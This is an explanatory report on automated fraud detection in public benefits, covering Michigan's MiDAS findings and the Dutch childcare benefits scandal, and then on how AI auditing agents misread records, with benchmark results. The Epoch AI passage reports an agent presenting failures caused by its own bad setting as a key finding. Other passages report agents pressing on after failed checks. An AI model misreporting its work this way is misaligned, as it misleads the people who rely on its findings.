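Each percentage covers only people who had not appealed, and is the share of their fraud findings that the agency itself reversed. The precision of the automated findings was therefore 7 percent in the first review and 15 percent in the final one. The figures do not measure MiDAS's error rate across all unemployment claims, or how many people had been entitled to every dollar they received. The Talent Investment Agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud.

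That explanation fits poorly with the May figures. Most of the reversals reported then involved averaged wages, which cannot prove an overpayment either. The agency may have found real overpayments mainly in cases the software had decided alone, or it may have counted people as overpaid because nobody had disproved the average. Its announcement does not give enough detail to tell which.

In the table, the error rate is half as high for cases with human review, but the review may not be the reason. The agency may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators, and Lawson found that staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the software. Staff and software both had to find fraud if a claimant had not replied.

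Michelle Davison's file lists employees' names beside every stage but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and the post office returned its first decision. After she gave the agency her new address in December 2014, it did not resend the questionnaire, but two weeks later it mailed a fraud finding there. She won a late appeal in 2017.

In other cases, "staff involvement" meant little more than opening a file. An employee opened the fraud cases against Mendyk, and an automatic process marked "batch" then moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions. Another employee typed in answers that Hyon Pak had handwritten two years earlier, and the batch process closed his cases about four hours later. The agency eventually reversed those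 findings.

Even the 44 percent failure rate for the investigators' findings is high. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 percent of all agency decisions appealed to them. People who appeal often believe they have a good case, and they can present new facts at a hearing. The investigators' findings failed slightly more often, even though none of the people in those cases had appealed.

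### The advice the agency ignored

CSG proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and that an examiner review it, but the agency did not adopt this safeguard for the automated findings. Although the review would have been better than nothing, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. With thousands of cases waiting, that would have given them a good reason to agree.

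Some of CSG's other advice, by contrast, favored finding more fraud. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh for claimants. It also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment resulted from a mistake. CSG did recommend telling people clearly that the form concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, but the agency left this out.

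Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud because findings should rest on substantial evidence. The 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the record does not make clear which director received his advice. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, said she had known of no real problems beyond "a hiccup here or there". The judges decided the Kester case and others in spring 2014.

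Moffett-Massey turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September a US Labor Department official wrote that every fraud finding required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make one. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. The department formally concluded in November that Michigan had broken federal rules, and the state later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

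Michigan Public reports that penalties and interest in a state fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from the fund to balance the budget. This does not prove that officials wanted false findings. But the state's accounts did not reveal the problem, because each wrong accusation appeared in them as income or as a debt to collect.

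### Zynda, Cahoo and Bauserman

Claimants brought three main lawsuits. *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case against agency officials, dealt with future conduct, and the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the fraud findings. In *Cahoo*, which began in 2017, five people sought damages from officials and contractors.

In 2019, the federal appeals court allowed the central claim in *Cahoo* to proceed. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the judges held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes someone's property. They rejected the claims of discrimination and unlawful seizure. At this stage the court had to assume that the complaint was accurate, including its allegation that a fraud finding immediately ended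 a person's benefits.

By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone the agency had accused through MiDAS, and had dismissed Pak's claim. The four remaining plaintiffs had all stopped drawing benefits before the agency accused them. In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the agency had sent them notices and offered them an appeal months or years before it took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, so Geskey and Moffett-Massey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages in that situation.

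Sutton expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices had violated due process, so the ruling did not vindicate MiDAS. One of the three judges dissented in part. Sutton's reasoning depends on treating a fraud finding as harmless until the state collects on it. The plaintiffs disputed this because the notices ended their eligibility and imposed penalties. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at the time.

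The contractors had argued that automatic adjudication was a "myth" because MiDAS did not use artificial intelligence and agency staff had handled the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson answered in 2020 that the plaintiffs were objecting to rigid rules that required a finding of fraud no matter who applied them, so the software's sophistication did not affect their argument.

Compensation came from *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in the state courts in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could recover money from the state (Michigan Public, 2022), and the attorney general then agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, more than 3,000 people were able to share the money (*Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted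 Final Approval*). That is less than $6,700 each on average.

The agency itself counted about 40,000 people wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Most got nothing from the settlement because it covered only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost a tax refund, without a chance to defend themselves. Many others had never paid. In the May 2017 figures, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of the reversed cases. But an accusation could still harm people who had paid nothing, for instance by preventing them from getting benefits after losing another job.

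Refunds were separate from this compensation. The agency had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, and in August 2017 it said it was returning more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed.

### The replacement of MiDAS

The agency kept using MiDAS for another eleven years after it turned off the automatic findings, with staff deciding which cases were fraud. A comparison in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023) suggests how much changed. In 2018 the agency opened 4,506 investigations into undeclared pay or work and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties in such cases, only about $8,000 more than it had once demanded from Cahoo alone. These penalties rose to almost $12.5 million in 2023, which the agency attributed largely to more data matching and better responses from employers.

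In April 2023 the agency hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement. The new platform, MiUI, partly opened in February 2026. In November the agency closed its offices, website and telephone lines for a week to move current and historical records out of the old system. *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026) reported that workers unable to certify their eligibility during the closure could do so afterwards.

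MiUI's full launch on 9 November 2026 immediately created a small data artifact. Workers now certify weekly instead of every two weeks. Because of this change and the week's closure, some people may receive notices that they certified late, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The agency has asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly. It says it will review each case individually and expects to find that in most cases the worker was not late or had a good reason.

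## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where paperwork errors counted as fraud

The Dutch tax authority took unsigned contracts and partly paid nursery bills as evidence of fraud, much as Michigan's unemployment agency took an unanswered questionnaire as proof that someone had lied. During the 2010s, the Dutch authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often the full amount they had received, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

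Corrupted data played a smaller part here than in Michigan. The parents' paperwork often did have gaps, and the main error was to treat those gaps as a sign of intent to commit fraud.

### A benefit paid before anyone checked it

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare, and the state reimburses part of the bill. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state's share ranges from 33.3 percent for high-income families to as much as 96 percent for low-income families. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, has run the scheme since 2005.

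The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the office and published its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020, when about 583,000 households received the benefit. The report explains that the office paid within eight weeks of an application, before anyone could check it, and reclaimed any excess long afterwards. Politicians had chosen this arrangement, which spares parents from paying the nursery first and waiting for a refund but requires them to predict their circumstances for the year.

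Suppose a father expects to earn €28,000 and to need three days of childcare a week. If he gets a raise, or his daughter starts going for only two days, he will have received too much and will have to repay the difference, even though he answered every question honestly. Repayments are routine in a scheme like this and do not suggest fraud.

Paying benefits in advance did attract some real fraud. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians went home with a little cash, and the group kept the rest. A University of Antwerp case study puts the loss at about €10 million. Politicians had been pressing the benefits office to fight fraud since 2011, and this affair made it concentrate on organised abuse.

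### How a €300 shortfall could become a €14,400 debt

Parents needed a signed contract with the nursery and had to pay their own share of the bill. If the signature was missing, or if they paid their share late or incompletely, the tax authority could reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments. The University of Antwerp traces this to Article 26 of the law on income-related benefits. The tax authority read the article as barring it from reducing a repayment to make it proportionate to the mistake, and the country's highest administrative court repeatedly upheld that reading.

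The difference between a proportionate correction and a full repayment is easy to calculate:

proportionate repayment = reimbursement rate × unpaid part of the bill

full repayment = reimbursement rate × whole bill

Suppose a nursery bills two invented families €15,000 each for a year, and both leave €300 unpaid.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share reimbursed | 96% | 33.3% |
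| Benefit received | €14,400 | €4,995 |
| Family's own share | €600 | €10,005 |
| Proportionate repayment | €288 | €100 |
| Full repayment | €14,400 | €4,995 |

Under the all-or-nothing practice, each family owes 50 times the proportionate amount, because the whole bill is 50 times the unpaid part. The poorer family owes almost three times as much as the richer one for the same omission, because the state had paid more of the poorer family's bill.

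A second rule based accusations on the amount of money involved. According to Amnesty International, if parents labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the tax authority assumed by default that they had acted with intent or gross negligence, without verifying it. Parents given this label could not repay in instalments, so they owed the whole sum at once.

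The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. But the amount a family owes is weak evidence of whether it was honest, and the all-or-nothing practice made the threshold almost meaningless, because any family that lost a benefit of more than €3,000 would cross it, however small the original mistake. Both families in the example would have stayed far below the threshold if they had owed only a proportionate repayment.

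Parents had to repay €27,500 to €30,000 on average, according to the University of Antwerp, and often owed late fees as well. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. Others went bankrupt or broke up under the strain.

### The risk classification model

In 2013 the tax authority began using software, a risk classification model, to choose which applications its staff should check. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later.

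The tax authority trained the model on past applications that it had classified as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Each month the model added up the points for every application and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. An employee said that staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The benefits office said instead that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below it.

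The model was self-learning in that it derived its points from examples instead of using weights set by a programmer. The eight scorecards the regulator obtained, dating from March 2016 to April 2019, suggest that it was retrained periodically, not after every case.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one alone. The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for nationality code 1, which presumably means "not Dutch", and minus 1 point for code 0. It also gives 8 points if the applicant's nationality is missing or unknown, so a gap in the population data could give a Dutch parent the same 8 points as a foreign one. It is unclear how often this nine-point difference decided who was checked.

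Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence, only for citizenship. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018 because, after retraining, it no longer helped to predict errors. The government later argued to Amnesty that considering citizenship was different from using nationality as a risk factor. This argument is unconvincing because the indicator raised people's scores for lacking Dutch nationality.

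The state secretary noted in a letter to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), that the government had already accepted the regulator's conclusions. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

The regulator also objected to the tax authority's old records of second nationalities. Until January 2014, the population register listed any second nationality a Dutch citizen held. Its replacement lists only their Dutch nationality, but the tax authority kept the data it had already received. So whether a file showed that a Dutch parent was also Moroccan, for example, could depend on when the tax authority had received the data. The risk model did not use second nationalities, but staff had looked them up in some fraud investigations.

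After a high score, the office could withhold the payment and ask the parent for documents. An official then decided whether the application was correct, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. In a different account from the University of Antwerp, software stopped payments without any human assessment. The difference matters because European law is stricter about decisions that a computer makes alone. The regulator's version, in which an official decided, is better supported because it rests on the tax authority's documents and interviews with its staff.

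The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, not the risk that it was fraudulent. If officials classified applications as incorrect because signatures were missing, and those cases became training examples, the model would learn to flag families who struggle with forms. Extra checks on foreign parents could also distort the training data, because officials find more mistakes among people they check more often.

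The Dutch system used machine learning, unlike the fixed rules in Australia and Michigan, but it only ranked applications. It could not read a contract, request a document or write up a finding, as an AI auditing agent could. Such an agent might explain correctly that the only problem was a missing signature, but under the Dutch repayment practice the family would still have lost the whole benefit.

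### Recovery targets, silence and a blacklist

The tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, and it did so by recovering enough money from suspected fraudsters. Amnesty International calls this requirement a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. A full repayment covered far more of the cost than a correction of a few hundred euros.

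Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often received no answer. Officials could not see why the software had picked a file, but an official who stopped a benefit over an unsigned contract knew what was wrong and could have told the family. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families and found that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh with them.

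Some investigations began with a group instead of an individual score. A team looking for organised fraud focused on childcare agencies and could bring all their customers under suspicion. After one alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. So at least 97 percent of them were investigated because they shared a nationality with the original suspects.

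Until February 2020, the tax authority also kept a blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (fraud signalling facility), or FSV, where staff recorded suspicions of fraud. It held entries on about 270,000 people and covered taxes as well as benefits. An entry could start with just a tip or a request for information from another agency. People did not know they were listed, and staff often failed to record when an investigation had cleared someone.

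If nobody removes a suspicion from a file, it becomes outdated data that the next official may take as current. In 2022, the regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million, in part because the authority had no legal basis for the blacklist and kept inaccurate and old entries in it.

### The parliamentary inquiries and the compensation

Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became widely known in 2018, and parliament appointed a committee to investigate in July 2020. Its report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, led to the cabinet's resignation. The cabinet admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

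A second parliamentary inquiry covered Dutch anti-fraud policy more broadly. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law), blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

The state promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. According to the vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to parliament's finance committee, about 60 percent of recognised victims received exactly that amount after a full assessment and the rest received more, for an average of about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which at that average suggests about 42,000 recognised parents. The total so far is around 170 times the University of Antwerp's estimate of what the Bulgarian fraud took.

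Some of this money may have gone to people the tax authority had not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The finance ministry is not asking for the money back.

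Insiders cited by NRC estimate that at most about 22,000 of the recognised parents were real victims. A published review of the files would be better evidence, but the estimate is a reason not to use the number of people compensated as a count of false accusations. Some victims may also never have applied.

The state, once too quick to reject claims, was now too quick to accept them. Wrongly accusing a parent is more harmful than wrongly compensating one. A mistaken payment costs the treasury €30,000 or more and may delay someone else's case, but a wrongly accused parent could lose a home.

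Officials have finished almost all the full assessments and are now working on claims for additional losses, according to the *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report. The government wants every parent entitled to this extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. One organisation that handles the claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

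The state may have to pay more compensation. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children, who had brought the case themselves. In early December, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

### Algorithm, law or officials

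Accounts of the scandal differ on how much blame the risk model deserves. Amnesty's report is mainly about the model, but it calls its subject a "small but important" part of the affair and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. The University of Antwerp study gives the software a larger role, arguing that it did great damage because it was very good at finding mistakes and the law tolerated none. The study also argues that automation magnified an already flawed process.

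The number of cases suggests that the model did not select most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent staff 8,400 from 2013 through 2019. That is a fifth of the number of recognised parents, or about two fifths if 20,000 of them were not real victims. The true share could be higher if staff checked every application with a score above 0.8, or lower because the model may have picked some families more than once and some selected applications must have passed the check.

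The tax authority's repayment demands were equally harsh however it had found the family. A parent could lose the whole benefit over a missing signature, whether they had a high risk score or their nursery was under investigation. Removing the citizenship indicator in 2018 made the selection less discriminatory but did not change how the authority handled repayments.

Those who blame the law can cite the highest administrative court, which approved full repayments for years. But in October 2019 the court changed its position and ruled that the tax authority could reduce a repayment to keep it proportionate, even though parliament had not changed the law. Judges and officials could therefore have read the law more leniently all along, though an official who followed the court's earlier rulings had a reasonable defence.

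That defence does not cover officials who inferred intent from a €3,000 debt or left parents' questions unanswered, because the court's rulings on full repayment required neither. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a government advisory committee concluded that the benefits office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and overstepped them.

On this evidence, the all-or-nothing practice caused most of the financial damage, and the way officials treated parents made it much harder to correct. The model and the nationality searches affected which families were harmed. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) cites a 2022 study by the Dutch human rights institute, which found that the tax authority's methods more often had severe effects on people with a foreign background. The model's citizenship indicator cannot account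 for all of that difference, because staff also searched by nationality outside the model, and poorer families, who received larger benefits, had more to lose.

### The 2026 call to end data-driven profiling

After the scandal, the government set up a state commission against discrimination and racism. In its May 2026 report, the commission called on public bodies to stop data-driven profiling, which it defines as using data to sort people into groups by shared characteristics or behaviour. It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone instead.

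The commission argued that models trained on old enforcement data repeat the bias of earlier checks. It added that people often do not know how an agency has scored them, and that agencies frequently cannot show that profiling works better than random selection. It also cited DUO, the student finance agency, whose checks for grant fraud had selected students with a migration background more often than others. If the government continues profiling anyway, the commission wants it to prove in advance that the effects are not discriminatory.

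Random checks would remove this kind of bias from the selection, but at a low rate they would do little to deter deliberate fraud. If officials picked 100 childcare cases a month at random from 583,000 households, the average household would be checked about once in 486 years. Checking everyone would catch more fraud at much greater expense. The commission's proposal also deals only with how the state chooses people to check, and a parent chosen at random would have fared no better under the old repayment practice.

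The commission repeated its advice in its final report in June, warning that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce unlawful discrimination (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026). On 10 June a member of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government has said it will respond to the recommendations and the final report together.

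## How AI agents audit records and where they go wrong

The software behind the Australian, Michigan and Dutch scandals applied rules or scores that people had set up beforehand. An AI auditing agent chooses its own searches, so it can find problems nobody thought to look for, but it can also misread a field in ways nobody foresaw.

### The agent's working loop

The language model in an agent only produces text. When that text includes a database query, a separate program runs it and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final report.

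In a typical audit, the agent starts by reading the schema. It infers what each field means, mostly from its name, and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. It inspects the rows returned, revises its idea or its query, and tries again. When the results seem to answer the instruction, it reports them.

The database catches some of the agent's mistakes, but mistakes about what the data means can go undetected through every turn of the loop. If the agent misspells a field's name, the database returns an error and the agent can correct the query. But if the agent takes status code 7 to mean "in prison" when it means "lives abroad", the query runs normally and returns what looks like a list of prisoners with pensions.

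### An audit of an invented pension register

Suppose a pension agency gives an AI agent a register of 2 million people and the instruction "find fraud". The register has two tables and no documentation. The `person` table holds birth dates, death dates and status codes. The `payment` table holds the month, amount and payment code of every payment.

The agent decides to look for dead people who draw pensions, and writes this query:

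`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM person WHERE birth_date < '1916-01-01' AND death_date IS NULL;`

It counts everyone who would now be at least 110 and has no recorded death. The table follows the audit from there.

| What the agent finds | Wrong guess | How a better agent catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 people over 110 with no death date | All of them draw pensions | It looks them up in the payment table |
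| 600 of them have payments this year | All 600 are dead, and someone is taking their money | It counts how often each birth date occurs |
| 540 of the 600 were born on 1 January 1900 | A criminal ring invented 540 pensioners | It finds that one office entered all 540 before 1985, and asks the agency about that date |
| 45 of the other 60 have payments with code R | R means "regular" | It finds an equal negative entry a week after each payment, which suggests that the bank returned the money |
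| 15 people have payments that nobody returned | The data prove fraud | It reports that someone needs to contact these 15 people |

An agent that stopped at the first row would repeat Musk and Trump's mistake with the Social Security file. If the average pension were 600 a month, an agent that stopped at the second row would report that the agency pays 4.3 million a year to 600 dead people. The careful agent would flag 15 people who together receive 108,000 a year, and would not call any of them a fraudster.

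All the mistakes in this audit are in interpreting the results, so every query could be correct. Even the careful agent, which explained why the register lists 540 people with the placeholder birth date as 126 years old, hasn't cleared them. Some may have died, and a search by age cannot identify those who have.

### Queries about fields that nobody has explained

Researchers have tested many of the skills in this audit separately. Current models usually write correct queries when the data are well labelled. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, correctly answered 92.1 percent of 240 questions about eight databases of recent public data, including house sales, earthquakes and crimes in Chicago. That figure counts 13 doubtful questions as failures. But the questions often named the field or code the model needed, so it had less to guess than an auditor of old records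 would.

AI agents score lower on database questions when field names are obscure. The agent in *APEX-SQL* (2026) explores the values in a database before choosing which fields to use. In February 2026, it correctly answered 70.7 percent of questions on BIRD, a widely used test, and 53.0 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses large company databases. Newer models may do better on both.

*EntSQL* (2026) tested questions that depend on a company's internal knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best average score, but it answered only 6.8 percent of 1,066 questions correctly from the schema alone. It answered 15.9 percent correctly when it had long company documents to read, and still only 21.4 percent when the researchers supplied the relevant evidence so that it did not have to search.

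The tests used different questions and systems, so the gap between 92 and 7 percent does not measure the value of documentation exactly. Many of the company questions also required long, complicated queries. A pension register with two tables is much simpler, so an agent might query it almost without error but still misread its codes.

If the documents don't explain a field, the agent may be able to ask someone. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), using a simulated customer based on a real four-month project at the software company Oracle. The customer began with a vague request and answered follow-up questions. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7 percent of the requirements the customer hadn't mentioned at first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 75.2 percent. Five models that anyone can download asked fewer questions and recovered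 between 42 and 49 percent.

Models also lost information they had obtained. Of 4,122 facts the customer disclosed, 874, or 21 percent, never reached the final document. An auditing agent with this weakness could learn from a clerk that a code's meaning had changed and then leave that out of its report. The scores are rough, because another language model did the grading and human checkers agreed with only about 71 percent of its labels on which facts the models had recovered.

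### Errors that produce no warning

The most direct test of how models handle data artifacts, *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is a year and a half old. It started with clean tables and questions that each had one correct answer, then planted artifacts in at most 10 percent of the rows. A model had to notice and handle the artifacts to answer correctly. The instructions told every model to watch for these kinds of artifacts.

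OpenAI's o4-mini, which could write and run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables. The table below shows its scores after the researchers planted each kind of artifact.

| Planted artifact | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Extreme values | A resting heart rate of 220 | 83% |
| Inconsistent formats | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79% |
| Placeholder or plainly wrong values | 9999 | 55% |
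| Missing values | A blank cell | 51% |
| Contradictions between fields | A trip that ends before it starts | 41% |

Much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, so these scores are probably too low for a current agent, but the way the models failed is still instructive. Some applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong with the data. In a pension register, this would delete living people's records, because most people with no death date are alive.

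More recent agents still miss outdated values. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents identical tool responses containing planted faults. All five did worst on faults that produced no error message, such as stale, contradictory or empty data. DeepSeek, the strongest overall, scored 29 out of 40 on these, and Llama scored 13. When the researchers asked for India's current population, three agents gave a figure from the 2011 census as if it were current. The other two read the year beside the figure and found a more recent figure.

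An agent that made this mistake with US citizenship data would treat the status recorded when someone received a Social Security number as that person's current status. The India question was easier in one respect, because the data included the year, while old records often don't show when a field was last updated.

### Carrying on after a failed check

Noticing a problem helps only if the agent then changes what it does. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 industrial tasks in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a factory cannot learn much from measurements taken with an unreliable gauge. At 40 points in the tasks, the researchers prepared both data that passed the check and data that failed it.

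The models correctly carried on 92 percent of the time when the data passed the check, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19 percent of the time when it failed. In 272 of the decisions with failing data, the model had correctly reported the result of the check, yet it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

The 19 percent rate is too high as a measure of the likely harm, because the researchers counted a forbidden analysis as an error even if the model's final report discarded it. Experts therefore read a sample of reports from 11 of the models. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47 percent of the decisions where the data had failed the check, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 61 percent.

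The original instructions did not say that stopping could count as finishing the task. After the researchers added this, one model's rate of correct stops rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its rate of correct continuations fell from 82 to 67 percent. The other 12 models still stopped correctly less than half the time.

In a fraud audit, stopping means reporting that the question cannot be answered from the records. The industrial tasks had explicit statistical rules for when to stop, but nobody has written a rule for how many identical birth dates make a pension register unfit for a search by age. An auditing agent would therefore have less guidance on when to stop.

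### The effect of a leading instruction

An agent told to "find fraud" may assume that fraud exists. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar effect with 1,800 sound questions about databases and 1,800 altered versions that no query could properly answer. Some of the altered questions contradicted themselves, asked for information that the database lacked, or were ambiguous. For example, a model asked about a "person with id 5" might assume that "person" means "actor" without saying so.

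The researchers tested 16 models with three instructions. In the first, they only asked for a query. In the second, they warned that the question might contain errors. In the third, they said that it did, even when it had none.

| Instruction | Flawed questions spotted, average | Sound questions accepted as valid, average | Claude Opus 5.5, sound questions accepted | GPT-6.1 Sol, sound questions accepted |
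|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| The question contains errors | 93% | 32% | 58% | 32% |

Without a warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, spotted only 49 percent of the flawed questions. When told that a question was flawed, the models caught nearly all the flawed questions but also rejected about two thirds of the sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted 70 percent of the sound questions, while the largest Qwen3.5 model accepted almost none.

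This result applies to fraud audits only by analogy, because the false statement was about the question, not about people in the records, and the models did not investigate a database over many steps. It is still a good reason to ask an agent *whether* the records contain signs of fraud, since that wording is closer to the milder warning.

With the milder warning, the models spotted 97 percent of the questions that contradicted themselves but only 24 percent of the ambiguous ones. The researchers also examined 8,000 failures across all three instructions, and in 73 percent of them the model had filled a gap with an assumption that neither the question nor the database supported. An agent does much the same thing when it decides on its own what an undocumented payment code means.

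### Flaws in the agent's own work

An agent can also cause an error itself and then report it as a discovery. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 realistic tasks to test whether they could do its staff's jobs, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

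A missing answer caused by a bad setting is the same kind of artifact as a missing death date caused by a reporting gap. Astra chose the setting itself, so it had all the information it needed to find the cause, but an agent auditing a 50-year-old register would usually have much less.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard the group expects of its employees, and that in research tasks the models relied on their first attempts. In the invented pension audit, the first attempt was the count of 41,000 people. The October test is somewhat reassuring because models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment, but an auditing agent has to do both.

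None of these studies planted artifacts in benefit records and counted how often agents falsely reported fraud, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The existing tests show weaknesses that could lead to false reports, but their scores cannot be converted into an error rate for an audit of a pension register.

### What agents could do better than people

An agent could also prevent some of the mistakes human auditors make. It can read thousands of pages of old manuals to find out what a code meant in 1983, which few audit teams have time to do. The *EntSQL* results suggest that this reading helps, although the agent may overlook the right passage.

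An AI agent can also run checks that an agency considers too expensive. HMRC, for example, dropped its early check of tax records because it lacked experienced staff. An agent could examine every family's tax records and refer only the difficult cases to an official. It could also list 20 innocent explanations for a cluster of identical birth dates and test each with a query, whereas a human team might test two or three.

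The best evidence on how AI agents audit records comes from scientific research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

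The agents could check those results by running code again. An auditing agent can do the same to confirm that 600 people over 110 have payments this year, but it can't use code to find out whether a particular pensioner is alive if nobody has recorded the death. Because agents work quickly, they can also search a register for hundreds of suspicious patterns, and some of those they find will have arisen by chance.

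### Tools that US agencies already use

Public statements about fraud detection often use "AI" for two different technologies. A statistical model, such as the one that ranked Dutch childcare applications, learns from past cases and gives each new case a score. It cannot read a letter or explain a discrepancy, but its developers can measure its error rate on old cases with known outcomes. A language model can read contracts and reports without training on the agency's own cases, but its answers can change with the wording of the instruction.

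| Tool | Technology | Output | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE script for Veterans Affairs contracts (2025) | Language model | Label marking a contract as dispensable | Staff review, then cancellation |
| Health department's review of state audits (2026) | ChatGPT and other AI tools | Analysis of problems in audit reports | Loss of federal money if the problems remain |
| Pandemic committee's fraud prevention engine | Probably a statistical model | Flag on an application | A closer look before the government pays |
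| Small Business Administration loan tool (2020) | Statistical model | Fraud-risk rating | Clearance of low-risk loans that earlier screening had flagged |
| Treasury's Do Not Pay | Data matching, with some machine learning | Match with a list of ineligible people or firms | A stopped payment |

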